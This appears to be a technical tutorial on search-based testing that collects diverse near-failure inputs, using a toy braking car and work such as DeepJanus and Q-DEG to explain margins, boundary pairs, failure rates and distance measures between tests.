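# Searching for a diverse archive of near-failure test inputs

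## What the search returns and why one worst case may not be enough

Search-based testing uses optimisation to find failures in software and machines. A search program generates an input, runs the system on it, measures how well the system performed and uses the measurement to choose further inputs. Some programs look for the single input that produces the most severe failure. Others return a set of inputs that are each close to the boundary where the system begins to fail but far from one another, so the set shows where several parts of that boundary lie.

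The system under test is the program, model or controlled machine whose failures the tester wants to find. A test input, or simply a test, fixes everything that the tester varies in one run, such as the shape of a road or the strokes of a handwritten digit. The margin is a number that measures how the run went. It is positive when the system passes, negative when it fails, and near zero when it is close to failing. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) defines margins for two systems. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the margin is its confidence in the right digit minus its highest confidence in any wrong one. For a simulated car that must keep its lane, the margin is half the lane's width minus the car's greatest distance from the lane's centre during the drive.

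The failure boundary is the set of inputs at which the system changes from passing to failing. Riccio and Tonella call it the frontier of behaviours. Their tool, DeepJanus, represents it by boundary pairs, each consisting of a passing input and a similar failing input. An input close to the boundary on either side is a near-failure input.

The validity domain is the set of inputs that a system must handle, and only failures inside it are defects. If a digit has become a scribble that no person could read, for example, misclassifying it is not a defect. Automated driving has a close counterpart, the operational design domain. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* as the operating conditions for which engineers designed a driving function. They say they know of no method for defining such a domain completely, so its edge can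 be vague.

The same review calls the number of scenarios that an automated car may meet "virtually infinite", so testing them all is impossible. Each complete run of the system on one test, called a rollout, also takes considerable time or computation. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) points out that a simulator with random elements needs many rollouts to evaluate a single scenario. The tester therefore has a budget, a fixed number of runs, and the search has to use it well.

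### A car that brakes for an obstacle

A small example makes these terms concrete. A car is travelling at speed v when an obstacle appears at a gap of g metres ahead. The speed lies between 5 and 25 m/s and the gap between 0 and 60 m. The car takes 0.5 s to react, and covers 0.5v metres in that time. It then brakes at 8 m/s². A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate a stops within v²/(2a) metres, which here is v²/16. The margin is the gap less the whole stopping distance:

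m = g − (0.5v + v²/16)

A positive margin is the distance left in front of the car when it stops, and a negative margin is how much more road it needed to stop.

The failure boundary is the curve g = 0.5v + v²/16. At 10 m/s the car needs a gap of 11.25 m, and at 20 m/s it needs 35 m, slightly more than three times as much. For a real system, the tester has no such formula and sees only the margin of each test after running it. With the toy car, anyone can check a search result against the true curve.

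Of all combinations of speed and gap, about 39 per cent lie on the failing side of the curve, but only one in thirty lies within a metre of it. A tester who picks speeds and gaps at random will therefore find many failures but few near-failures.

### How the search works

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate tests. In each round it copies some of them and makes small changes to the copies (mutation); many versions also combine two candidates into one. It then scores the candidates with a fitness function and keeps the best scorers for the next round (selection). For the braking car, suppose the fitness function rewards margins close to zero and the population contains the test v = 12, g = 40, which has a margin of 25 m. A mutation to v = 14, g = 33 has a margin of 13.75 m, so it scores better than its parent. A further mutation to v = 18 at the same gap reduces the margin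 to 3.75 m. Over many rounds, such changes move the population to the curve, although the algorithm has no access to the formula. If the fitness function instead rewarded the lowest margin, the population would move towards high speeds and short gaps.

Selection on fitness alone can crowd the population into one part of the input space. Riccio and Tonella found in preliminary experiments that their search covered only a tiny portion of the boundary unless they also rewarded distance between tests. That reward comes from novelty search, which favours candidates whose behaviour differs from what the search has already found and so puts less pressure on reaching the best scores. In its original form, novelty search has no other goal. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, see some promise in that for testing, because a pass or fail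 verdict alone doesn't show when a failure is near. Where a margin exists, though, ignoring it is wasteful. In the braking example, pure novelty search on speed and gap would scatter tests over all the combinations, and most of them would land far from the curve.

Quality-diversity search pursues both aims together. It builds up an archive of tests as it runs and returns that archive at the end. The tester supplies a quality score and a descriptor, which is a short list of measured features that distinguish tests from each other. In MAP-Elites, a widely used quality-diversity algorithm, the tester divides the descriptor's range into cells, and each cell holds the best test found for it so far. A new test enters the archive if its cell is empty or if it scores better than the test already there. The algorithm then mutates archive members to produce the next candidates, so a good test in one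 cell can lead to a good test in another. Mazouni and colleagues describe the general loop in four steps, repeated until the budget runs out: produce new candidates from selected tests, run them and record their scores and descriptors, offer each one to the archive, and update any scores the archive maintains. Some archives use distance instead of cells. In DeepJanus, a new boundary pair enters if it is far enough from its nearest neighbour in the archive, and otherwise competes with that neighbour for its place.

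A quality-diversity archive may or may not lie near the failure boundary, depending on its quality score. Nikolaidis gives the example of a robot arm that moves a pot to a stove after a distracted user has forgotten to pour out the boiling water. His descriptor combines how rationally the user behaves with the distance from the pot to the stove, and his quality score rises as the task goes worse. The archive therefore collects the worst outcome found for each combination of user behavior and distance. With the same sort of score and four speed bands, an archive for the braking car would fill with tests at zero gap, each at the highest speed in its band. If the score rewarded margins close to zero instead, the four tests would lie along the curve.

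### One extreme point or several points along the curve

A successful worst-case search on the braking car returns v = 25, g = 0, with a margin of −51.6 m. No car could pass this test, because the obstacle is already touching the bumper when it appears. A near-failure archive with one slot for each 5 m/s speed band might return the following tests instead.

| Speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Stopping distance (m) | Margin (m) | Result |
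|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.2 | 8.0 | +0.2 | pass |
| 12 | 14.7 | 15.0 | −0.3 | fail |
| 16 | 24.1 | 24.0 | +0.1 | pass |
| 24 | 47.6 | 48.0 | −0.4 | fail |

The worst case shows an engineer how large the shortfall can become and provides a case to replay and study. Its location is less informative in this example. More speed always lowers the margin and a larger gap always raises it, so the minimum is at the highest speed and smallest gap whether the brakes are good or bad. A car that took a full second to react would have its worst case at the same speed and gap, with a margin of −64.1 m.

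The engineer learns from the archive roughly how much room the car needs at low, medium and high speed. The slower reaction would show up as a shift of the whole curve, from 11.25 to 16.25 m at 10 m/s and from 35 to 45 m at 20 m/s. But none of the four tests shows how bad a failure can get, because each is a near miss or a light touch.

Suppose the requirements oblige the car to stop for any obstacle that appears at least 40 m ahead. The worst case at zero gap falls outside this validity domain. A second search inside the domain would return v = 25, g = 40, with a margin of −11.6 m, which tells the engineer that the car breaks its requirement and by how much at most. In the archive, the car begins to fail at gaps well under 40 m at the three lower speeds, where it isn't required to stop. The test at 24 m/s fails at a gap of 47.6 m, so it is a real defect. The formula puts the start of the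 defective range at about 21.6 m/s, and a few more archive members between 16 and 24 m/s would have located it without the formula.

Mazouni and colleagues, who test decision-making programs trained by trial and error, argue against collecting as many failures as the budget allows, because many of them may be nearly identical, such as repeats of one car crash. They think diverse faults are more useful to developers repairing a model and show the range of its wrong decisions. The spread of the faults can also serve as a rough measure of coverage, which is otherwise hard to measure for a neural network.

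### The safety standard behind the idea

To explain how the failure boundary could be used in practice, Riccio and Tonella cite ISO/PAS 21448, a 2019 preliminary specification on the safety of assisted and automated driving. They read it as requiring developers to identify unsafe situations, show that these are sufficiently implausible, and take countermeasures against any that are plausible. Boundary inputs suit that task because people can inspect them and judge whether they could occur. In the lane-keeping experiment, the boundary of a well-trained system consisted almost entirely of roads that violate civil engineering best practices, while the boundary of a poorly trained one included many valid roads.

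In June 2022, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) replaced the preliminary text with a full standard, ISO 21448. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers unreasonable risk from hazards that arise when a function's specification or performance falls short, even though no component has broken. According to its introduction, the typical causes, such as a failure to perceive the surroundings correctly, are particularly relevant to machine learning. The 2022 edition is still current, but ISO lists it as due for revision and opened the working-draft stage for its successor on 3 July 2026.

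"Implausible" only loosely summarizes what the current edition requires. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) quotes the edition's ultimate goal, an argument that "the residual risk caused by these scenarios is sufficiently low". That risk depends on severity as well as probability, so an unlikely failure may still be unacceptable if it would kill someone. An archive of boundary tests only records where failures begin. The developer also needs traffic data to estimate how often such inputs arise, and further analysis to estimate how much harm would follow.

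The standard also leaves the choice of search method open. It classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or not, and one of its aims is to shrink the unknown and hazardous group. But according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023), it specifies no technique for generating scenarios and no metric for deciding whether a set of them is good enough. The paper reviewed 159 articles on scenario generation and concluded that existing techniques did not produce scenarios that met the standard's requirements. A developer who relies on a near-failure archive therefore has to justify the method independently.

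### The order of the work

Much of that justification rests on choices the tester makes before the first run. The tester first defines near failure, since a margin of one metre is a narrow escape at 24 m/s but a quarter of the stopping distance at 5 m/s. The tester then defines the distance between tests, which for the braking car means deciding how many metres of gap count for as much as 1 m/s of speed. The archive rule has to come after both definitions, because the rule determines which tests qualify and which are too alike to keep together. The search then runs until it has used up its budget. Afterwards, the tester checks whether the archive has missed parts of the boundary and whether its tests lie inside the validity domain.

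## Deciding what counts as near failure

The tester seldom knows where the failure boundary is, so near failure has to be judged from test results. These can be a margin, a pass or fail verdict, the program's output, or the verdicts of several runs of the same test. Each kind of result supports a different rule for near failure, and the rules can give different classifications for the same test.

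### A band around zero margin

The simplest rule accepts a test when its margin lies within a tolerance ε of zero:

|m| ≤ ε

With ε = 0.5 m, the braking car at 20 m/s is near failure at any gap from 34.5 to 35.5 m. The rule needs one run per test, but someone has to define a margin for the system first.

Written out as formulas, the digit and lane margins of Riccio and Tonella show what this involves. The last step of their digit classifier, called softmax, converts raw scores for the ten digits into positive confidences that add up to 1. If p(c) is the confidence in the right digit, the margin is

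m = p(c) − max p(j), taken over every wrong digit j

An image of a 5 that gets 0.48 for "5" and 0.45 for "6" therefore has a margin of 0.03. For the lane-keeping car, w is the lane's width and d(t) is the car's distance from the lane's centre at time t:

m = min (w/2 − d(t)), taken over the whole drive

In a lane 4 m wide, a car that strays at most 1.9 m from the center has a margin of 0.1 m. Computing the digit margin requires the classifier's confidences, and computing the lane margin requires the car's position throughout the drive.

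Confidence doesn't reliably show how far an image is from misclassification. When only two digits are in contention, the margin equals tanh(s/2), where s is the right digit's lead in raw score. A band of 0.1 then includes images with leads of up to about 0.2. A second network whose raw scores are exactly ten times as large would classify every image the same way, so its failure boundary would be identical. But an image with a lead of 0.2 in the original network would have a lead of 2 in the second, and its margin would rise from 0.1 to 0.76. The same band would therefore extend only a tenth as far from the boundary. A tester who used the same value of ε for both networks would find fewer near-failures in the second only because it is more confident.

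Riccio and Tonella measure the lane margin from the car's centre of mass, so it reaches zero when the middle of the car crosses the edge of the lane. If a car 1.8 m wide drives 1.5 m off the centre of a 4 m lane, its margin is still +0.5 m, although its wheels are 0.4 m over the line. To measure from the wheels instead, a tester would have to subtract half the car's width. Because the margin is a minimum, it also reflects only the worst moment, so a car that nearly leaves the lane once can get the same margin as one that nearly leaves it at every bend.

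One tolerance may not suit every test, because the same margin can be lost with a smaller increase in speed when the car is moving fast. At 20 m/s, the braking car loses a 0.5 m margin if its speed rises by 0.17 m/s, but at 5 m/s the rise must be 0.44 m/s. The tester could make ε a fraction of the stopping distance. At 2 per cent, the band would extend 0.7 m on either side of the curve at 20 m/s and 8 cm at 5 m/s.

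Some systems need a margin measured in time. *LAST-V2X* (2026), a method for testing vehicle safety applications that rely on radio messages, looks at the disturbances that ended before the next decision and records the shortest time between the end of a disturbance and that decision. This margin applies only to runs that did not fail, so a band built on it includes near misses but leaves out slight failures.

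### A boundary pair

DeepJanus uses boundary pairs instead of a band. At 20 m/s, gaps of 35.5 m and 34.5 m form such a pair, with margins of +0.5 m and −0.5 m. The car begins to fail somewhere between the two gaps.

To steer the search towards such pairs, Riccio and Tonella define a fitness function, f₂, from the margins m₁ and m₂ of the two members:

f₂ = m₁ × m₂ if the product is positive, and −1 otherwise

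The search tries to make f₂ as small as possible. Two passing tests at gaps of 45 m and 40 m have margins of 10 and 5, so their product is 50. At gaps of 36.5 m and 36 m the product is 1.5, which is better. The product for two failing tests is also positive, and it shrinks as they approach the boundary from the other side. Once one test passes and the other fails, f₂ drops to −1.

The function then can't distinguish between pairs that have one pass and one fail. Gaps of 60 m and 10 m, with margins of +25 m and −25 m, also score −1, even though this pair shows only that the car begins to fail somewhere in a range of 50 m. DeepJanus therefore needs a separate measure of closeness within the pair. Its other fitness function rewards a pair for being far from the archive and subtracts the distance between the pair's members, multiplied by a constant k. When only one of two pairs can have a place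 in the archive, DeepJanus keeps the one whose members are closer together.

Neither mechanism guarantees a narrow pair. Riccio and Tonella set k to 0.1 for digits and 0.01 for roads, which gives closeness much less weight than distance from the archive. They describe no upper limit on the distance within a pair, so a wide pair in a sparsely covered region can stay in the archive until a narrower one is found nearby. A tester can add a limit, such as requiring the two braking tests to have the same speed and gaps that differ by no more than 1 m.

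A pair doesn't need a margin, only a pass or fail verdict for each member. For the braking car at 20 m/s, the tester could start from a failure at a gap of zero and a pass at 60 m, run the test halfway between them, and keep the half with one passing end and one failing end. Six such runs shrink the interval from 60 m to 0.94 m. Riccio and Tonella argue that a failure paired with a similar passing input is also more likely to be a valid case than a failure found alone, which may lie far outside anything the system has to handle.

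Pairs can be misleading when the same test may pass on one run and fail on the next. Two neighbouring tests may then get different verdicts by chance, even well away from the region where failures become common. Running both tests several times reduces this risk but requires proportionally more rollouts.

### The program derivative

A great deal of ordinary software has neither a margin nor an oracle, which is an automatic way to decide whether an output is right. Feldt and Dobslaw (2019), in *Towards Automated Boundary Value Testing with Program Derivatives and Search*, proposed searching such software for places where a small change of input causes a large change of output. For a program P and two inputs a and b, they define a program difference quotient:

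Q(a, b) = (distance between outputs P(a) and P(b)) / (distance between inputs a and b)

The program derivative at a is this quotient when b is the input nearest to a. For structured inputs such as graphs or databases, it may be unclear which input is nearest, so they suggest that a search may do better with the quotient between any two inputs.

*Automated black-box boundary value detection* is a later paper that builds a testing tool on the idea. It illustrates the idea with bytecount, a widely copied function that turns a number of bytes into readable text. The paper's simplest output distance is the difference in length between two outputs.

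| Inputs | Outputs | Output distance | Input distance | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99,949 and 99,950 | 99.9 kB and 100.0 kB | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 99,949 and 99,951 | 99.9 kB and 100.0 kB | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 99,951 and 99,952 | 100.0 kB and 100.0 kB | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The pair that brackets the change most tightly has the highest of the three quotients. Calculating the quotients requires only two distance functions and the ability to run the program, so a tester can do it without a specification or source code.

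The choice of those functions affects what the tester finds. Difference in text length is quick to compute, but it is zero for a change from 99.8 kB to 99.9 kB. It also gives a quotient of 2 for the change from 999.9 MB to 1.0 GB and 1 for the change from 9B to 10B. A distance based on which characters the two texts share reverses that order, giving 0.63 and 0.75 respectively. Feldt and Dobslaw recommend a general-purpose distance that uses compression to estimate how much two objects have in common, but the later paper warns that this can be slow and may work badly on short texts.

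A high quotient marks a change in behaviour, but that change may be correct. For example, bytecount should round 99,950 bytes to 100.0 kB. In *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis*, Dobslaw, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and Feldt (2020) distinguish a program's actual boundaries from the expected ones, which come from its specification or from someone's analysis. The tester looks for places where the two differ. They found that the date library of the Julia programming language accepted dates later than the maximum it reported. When they tried 31 December of the year after that maximum, the library raised no error but returned 28 as the day of the month.

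Error messages can partly replace the missing oracle. The bytecount tool sorts its pairs by whether both outputs are normal, both are errors, or one is normal and the other is an error. At around 10²¹ bytes, one more byte changes the output from "1000.0 EB" to an error because the function runs out of units. These two inputs form a boundary pair in the full sense, with a failure on one side. But an error can also be the right response, as when a date function rejects day 0 of February, so someone still has to judge each mixed pair.

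For a system that already has a margin, the tests with the highest quotients may not be near the boundary. If the braking car's output is its margin, changing the gap by 1 m changes the output by 1 m everywhere, so the quotient is 1 however close the test is to the boundary. Changing the speed gives the highest quotients near 25 m/s, whatever the gap. If the output is instead 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the quotient is zero when both tests are on the same side of the boundary. When they are on opposite sides, it is one divided by the distance between them, so closer pairs rank higher.

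### A failure rate between 0 and 1

When a system behaves randomly, one run is not enough to tell whether a test passes. Suppose the braking car's reaction time varies evenly between 0.4 and 0.6 s from run to run. At 20 m/s, its stopping distance varies between 33 and 37 m. The car always fails at gaps below 33 m, never fails above 37 m, and sometimes fails in between. A natural rule is to call a test near failure if its failure rate is strictly between 0 and 1.

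Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, apply this rule to models that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Their method, Q-DEG, varies the robot's surroundings, including object positions, lighting and the camera's pose. It runs the robot k times in each environment and scores the environment as follows:

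score = failures / k if at least one rollout succeeds, and 0 if all k fail

They call an environment feasibly adversarial if its failure rate is above 0 and below 1. Excluding total failure serves their purpose because they later train the robot on its own successful rollouts, and an environment without any gives the robot nothing to imitate. The exclusion also removes environments where the task is impossible. The rule needs only a success or failure verdict for each rollout, but it requires several rollouts per environment and some randomness between them. In a fully deterministic simulator, all k rollouts would have the same result, so no test would qualify.

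Zhao and colleagues use k = 4, so whether the rule accepts a test depends heavily on chance. A test with true failure rate p fails all four times with probability p⁴. For p = 0.9 that is 0.66, so the rule discards such a test about two times in three. For p = 0.05, the chance of at least one failure and at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁴ − 0.05⁴, or 19 per cent. With the variable reaction time, the braking car has a failure rate of 0.9 at a gap of 33.4 m and 0.05 at 36.8 m. These gaps are about equally far from the 35 m gap, where the car fails half the time. The table gives the chance that the rule accepts each of the three tests.

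| Gap at 20 m/s (m) | True failure rate | Accepted with 4 rollouts | Accepted with 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36.8 | 0.05 | 19% | 56% |
| 35.0 | 0.5 | 88% | nearly 100% |
| 33.4 | 0.9 | 34% | 81% |

With 16 rollouts, the chance of wrongly discarding the test at 33.4 m falls from 66 to 19 per cent, but the test at 36.8 m becomes much more likely to enter the archive. This is correct under the rule, because that test's failure rate of 0.05 is above zero, but it may not be what the tester wants. If a robot drops an object once in a hundred runs wherever the object stands, then with enough rollouts nearly every environment will count as near failure. The tester can prevent this by requiring a narrower range, such as between 4 and 12 failures out of 16. A test with a failure rate of 0.05 then enters the archive less than 1 per cent of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5 enters 98 per cent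 of the time. The narrower range would also usually exclude a test with a rate of 0.9, as intended.

Running more rollouts per test reduces the number of tests the tester can try. Zhao and colleagues allow 3,200 rollouts for each method they compare in simulation, which covers 800 environments at four rollouts each or 200 at sixteen. Four rollouts may be enough to find promising regions, since a search that discards one good environment may find a similar one later, but they are too few to report a failure rate. Three failures out of four occur 25 per cent of the time when the true rate is 0.5 and 29 per cent of the time when it is 0.9, so that result hardly distinguishes the two rates.

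A tester who only wants to know whether the rate lies strictly between 0 and 1 can stop as soon as a test has both passed and failed. With a limit of 16 rollouts, a test with a rate of 0.5 needs three on average. Tests that always pass or always fail still use all 16. Stopping early also makes the estimate of the rate less precise.

### Margins that are flat or that jump

A small margin means that the outcome was close to failure, but it may still take a large change of input to make the system fail. Suppose a redesigned car brakes only as hard as it must to stop 0.3 m short of the obstacle. At 20 m/s, it would stop with 0.3 m to spare whether the obstacle appeared 36 m or 60 m ahead. A band of 0.5 m accepts both tests, although the obstacle in the second would have to appear about 25 m closer for the car to hit it.

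A poorly chosen measure can also be constant on only one side of the boundary. If the tester records the speed at which the car hits the obstacle, every passing test gets zero. The original car, travelling at 20 m/s, hits at about 1.3 m/s when the gap is only 10 cm too short. A band of 1 m/s would therefore accept every passing test, however safe, and reject this narrow failure. The bytecount paper raises a similar concern about the program derivative, which may be high at a boundary but nearly constant everywhere else, giving a search little guidance on which direction to take.

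When a measure is flat, testers often substitute one that varies smoothly. Humeniuk, Ben Braiek and colleagues did this in *In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators* (2024), using simulated robot arms that move boxes from a conveyor belt to a pallet. Success is yes-or-no, so they guided the search by the vision model's error in estimating each box's position and angle. They called a passing test a near-fail if an estimate was off by more than 1 cm or 5 degrees.

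The substitute worked well for an arm with a suction gripper, where 97 per cent of the failures involved a vision error. It worked less well for an arm that gripped boxes between two fingers. In about 1,100 tests each, the guided search found 112 near-fails and random testing found 33, but the guided search found only 34 failures and random testing found 27. Of those 61 failures, 40 happened while the vision estimates were within tolerance, for example because some boxes stood too close together for the fingers to fit between them. Vision still mattered, since only two of the tests that had produced failures or near-fails failed again after the team retrained the model. The tolerances were probably too loose for that gripper, and a near-fail in the vision model was a weak sign of a near-fail in the task.

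A margin that jumps causes the opposite problem. For example, the braking car, travelling at 20 m/s, might detect a light-coloured obstacle at 50 m but one a single shade darker only at 20 m. Its margin would then drop from +15 m to −15 m with no value in between. A search restricted to a narrow band around zero would accept neither test and miss this part of the boundary. The pair rule would find it, because the two shades are almost the same and the verdicts differ.

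The tester can therefore use the margin to guide the search and check the results by changing the inputs. For each test to be reported, the tester moves each input up and down in turn by a small agreed amount and sees whether the verdict changes. The braking car has two inputs, so this takes four extra runs, and the redesigned car's test at 60 m would fail the check. The check can miss a failure that appears only when two inputs change together. The number of extra runs also grows with the number of inputs. Q-DEG varies 25 parameters, so each environment has 50 neighbours. At four rollouts per neighbour, checking one environment takes 200 rollouts, and a budget of 3,200 would cover only 16 environments.

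## Measuring how different two tests are

A near-failure rule determines which tests qualify for the archive. To keep the archive diverse, the tester also needs to choose a distance, which is a rule that gives a number for how different any two tests are. The distance can compare the inputs, the system's behaviour during the runs, or the activity inside the system. Two tests may be close by one of these measures and far apart by another.

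### Units and scaling

For the braking car, the ordinary straight-line distance between two tests, called Euclidean distance, is

d = √((difference in speed)² + (difference in gap)²)

With speeds in m/s and gaps in metres, this formula gives a 1 m/s difference in speed the same weight as a 1 m difference in gap. The tester could instead scale both inputs to run from 0 to 1, using (v − 5)/20 for speed and g/60 for the gap. A 1 m/s difference then counts as much as a 3 m difference. The table compares the test at v = 16, g = 24.1 with two other near-failures.

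| Other test | Difference in speed (m/s) | Difference in gap (m) | Raw distance | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 8, g = 8.2 | 8 | 15.9 | 17.8 | 0.48 |
| v = 22, g = 41.5 | 6 | 17.4 | 18.4 | 0.42 |

The slower test is closer in raw units, but the faster test is closer after scaling, so an archive with room for only one of them would keep a different test depending on whether the distance was scaled. If the tester recorded gaps in centimetres without scaling, the two distances would be about 1,590 and 1,740, and speed would barely affect them.

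Dividing by the range removes the dependence on units but makes the result depend on the ranges chosen. If the tester extended the gap range to 120 m, 1 m/s would count for as much as 6 m, even though the tests were the same. Knowledge of the system can suggest a better weight. Each extra 1 m/s adds about 3 m to the stopping distance at 20 m/s, which matches the original scaling, but only 1.5 m at 8 m/s.

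### Comparing the inputs

For handwritten digits, Riccio and Tonella use the Euclidean distance between the pixel values of two images. They subtract one image from the other pixel by pixel, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, so the sum has 784 terms.

This distance can be large for two images that a person would call the same. Suppose an image shows a vertical stroke one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, with ink as 1 and background as 0. Moving the stroke one pixel to the right changes 40 pixels, so the distance is √40, or about 6.3. Moving it ten pixels gives the same distance. Erasing it changes only 20 pixels and gives a distance of about 4.5, so the blank image is closer to the original than the slightly shifted one is.

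Roads need a different measure because the order of their bends matters. Riccio and Tonella use a weighted Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, between sequences of points and angles sampled along each road. The basic version is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another, and a weighted version counts some edits more than others. As a simplified example, suppose one road runs straight, left, right, left, right, left, and another runs left, right, left, right, left, straight. They differ at all six positions, but their basic edit distance is only 2, because deleting "straight" from the start of the first road and adding it at the end makes them identical.

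Edit distance also counts differences that had no effect on the result. If the car leaves its lane at the first bend on each of two roads, differences in the later bends can make the edit distance large even though both runs failed in the same place for the same reason.

DeepJanus has to compare boundary pairs, so it needs a rule for matching their members. For pairs x and y, with members x₁, x₂ and y₁, y₂, the distance is the smaller of

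(d(x₁, y₁) + d(x₂, y₂))/2 and (d(x₁, y₂) + d(x₂, y₁))/2

If a copy of the braking pair with gaps of 35.5 m and 34.5 m at 20 m/s lists the two tests in reverse order, matching first with first and second with second gives an average distance of 1 m. The crossed matching gives zero. DeepJanus uses the smaller distance, so the copy counts as a duplicate. A pair's sparseness is its distance to the nearest pair in the archive.

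The tester can calculate input distances before running anything, and so avoid using rollouts on near-copies. But these distances don't measure whether the system responds to the difference. For example, a new table colour may change most of a robot's camera image but none of its movements.

### Comparing what the system did

A behaviour distance compares records of the runs. Putze, de Graaff and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes*, describe each road user by its position, velocity and acceleration in two directions at every time step. They then compare two scenarios in three ways:

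- The mean Euclidean distance compares the two records at the same moments and averages the differences.
- Dynamic time warping stretches parts of either record to line up similar moments, then adds the differences that remain.
- The discrete Fréchet distance also looks for the best alignment, but returns the largest difference left after it instead of the total.

Suppose the braking car makes two runs at 20 m/s, and the obstacle appears one second later in the second run. The car slows down in the same way both times, but the two speeds differ by 8 m/s for 1.5 s, so the mean Euclidean distance between the speed records is well above zero. Dynamic time warping lines up the two braking phases and gives a distance of zero.

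That is useful when the delay doesn't matter, but sometimes the delay is the fault. Suppose the obstacle appears at the same moment in both runs, but the second car takes 1 s to react instead of 0.5 s. Its speed record again has the same shape, so time warping on speed alone gives a difference of zero, although this car needs another 10 m of road. Adding position to the record would reveal the difference, but the tester would then have to decide how many metres of difference in position count as much as a 1 m/s difference in speed.

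Other behaviour distances compare summaries of the runs. *Dynasto* (2026), a method for testing automated driving, converts each failure into a sequence of events between the tested car and an adversarial one, then groups failures with similar sequences. The margin is a poor summary for telling near-failures apart because their margins are all similar.

Straight-line distance can also mislead when only some behaviours are possible. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, studied an artificial problem whose possible behaviours all lie on a spiral. Points on neighbouring turns are close in a straight line but far apart along the curve, so the choice of distance changed which points counted as most novel. In repeated searches without an archive, only those that used distance along the curve and unbiased mutations reached full coverage.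 A large archive eventually compensated for using straight-line distance. Testers of real systems rarely know the shape of the possible behaviours, so they usually can't calculate distance along it.

### Comparing activity inside the system

Zhao and colleagues measure diversity using the robot model's internal activations, the numbers that a network's units produce. At the start of each rollout, Q-DEG records the activations in the last hidden layer before the part that generates actions. It averages these over the rollouts for one environment to get a policy embedding of 1,024 to 4,096 numbers, depending on the model. If moving a lamp makes little difference to the model, the embeddings for the two lamp positions should be close, even if the camera images are not.

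One of the three models Zhao and colleagues tested generates actions from random noise, so its activations can vary even when the scene is the same. They therefore compute its embedding in a separate calculation that begins from a fixed starting point. Otherwise, the noise would account for part of the distance between two environments.

Because Q-DEG takes the embedding at the start, it can miss differences that develop later. For example, the robot might drop the bowl in one scene and knock over the plate in another that looks similar. The distance is also specific to one model, so retraining that model could change which environments are close.

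Zhao and colleagues measured the final diversity with a different distance from the one that guided the search. They passed an overview image of each environment through DINOv2, a separate vision model, and compared the resulting embeddings. By this measure, Q-DEG's environments were more diverse than those from random variation or from a search that maximised failure alone. This is better evidence than a high score on Q-DEG's own distance would have been, but it doesn't show that the robot failed for different reasons in scenes that looked different.

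### Many dimensions, and the cost of reducing them

Long lists of measurements also make distances harder to tell apart. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2021) note in *BR-NS* that, for many distributions of points, the ratio between the distances to the nearest and furthest neighbours approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows. Euclidean distance combines the differences in all dimensions, and large and small differences tend to average out when there are many independent dimensions. The table shows this for pairs of random points, with each coordinate distributed uniformly between 0 and 1.

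| Dimensions | Average distance | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 48% |
| 25 | 2.03 | 0.24 | 12% |
| 1,024 | 13.06 | 0.24 | 2% |

Among random points in 1,024 dimensions, nearly every pair is about 13 apart. A test's nearest neighbour is so hardly closer than the others that a little noise can change which one is nearest. Salehi and colleagues report that most behaviour descriptions in novelty search have fewer than eight dimensions. Real measurements are usually less scattered than random points because many of them rise and fall together.

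Q-DEG avoids the problem by using principal component analysis to reduce each embedding to two numbers. The analysis finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most, and the two numbers are an embedding's positions along the first two. These two components keep about half the variance, and each later component adds much less. Using only two numbers also makes it practical to divide the embeddings into grid cells. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the reduction may discard information relevant to the task.

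Keeping a high share of the variance doesn't guarantee keeping the important information. If tests for the braking car are spread evenly over the input ranges in raw units, the first principal component is the gap, and it keeps 90 per cent of the variance. Reducing the tests to that component would put v = 12, g = 35 at the same point as v = 25, g = 35, even though the first test passes with 20 m to spare and the second fails by 16.6 m.

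BR-NS measures novelty without computing distances between tests. It trains one small neural network to reproduce the output of another, whose random weights stay fixed. The trained network's error is small for behaviours like those it was trained on and should be large for unfamiliar ones, so the error serves as the novelty score. Salehi and colleagues ran BR-NS on a 32-dimensional problem but left open whether it overcomes the weakness of distances in high dimensions.

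### Checking the distance against known causes

Before relying on a distance, a tester can check whether it helps to tell different faults apart. Engineers examine the failing input from each boundary pair in a sample to find the cause of the failure. They then select some pairs of failures with the same cause and some with different causes. The tester compares each same-cause pair with each different-cause pair and counts how often the same-cause pair is closer together. With 20 pairs of each kind, there are 400 comparisons. A count near 200 means the distance is no better than chance, while a count of 340 means the same-cause pair was closer 85 per cent of the time. The sample should include same-cause failures that look unlike each other, since these are the hard cases. If the tester uses the sample to adjust the scaling, the final check needs a fresh sample.

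A distance can fail this check even on a tiny program. *Improving Test Distance for Failure Clustering with Hypergraph Modelling* (An, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with six components, two of them faulty. Test X runs components 2, 3 and 5, and fails because of component 3. Test Y runs 1 and 4, test Z runs 2, 4 and 5, and both fail because of component 4. Two other tests run 1, 2, 5 and 6, and pass. Hamming distance is the share of all components that only one of the two tests ran. Jaccard distance is the same share, leaving out components that neither test ran.

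| Pair | Cause | Hamming | Jaccard | An and colleagues' distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Z | different | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Y and Z | same | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

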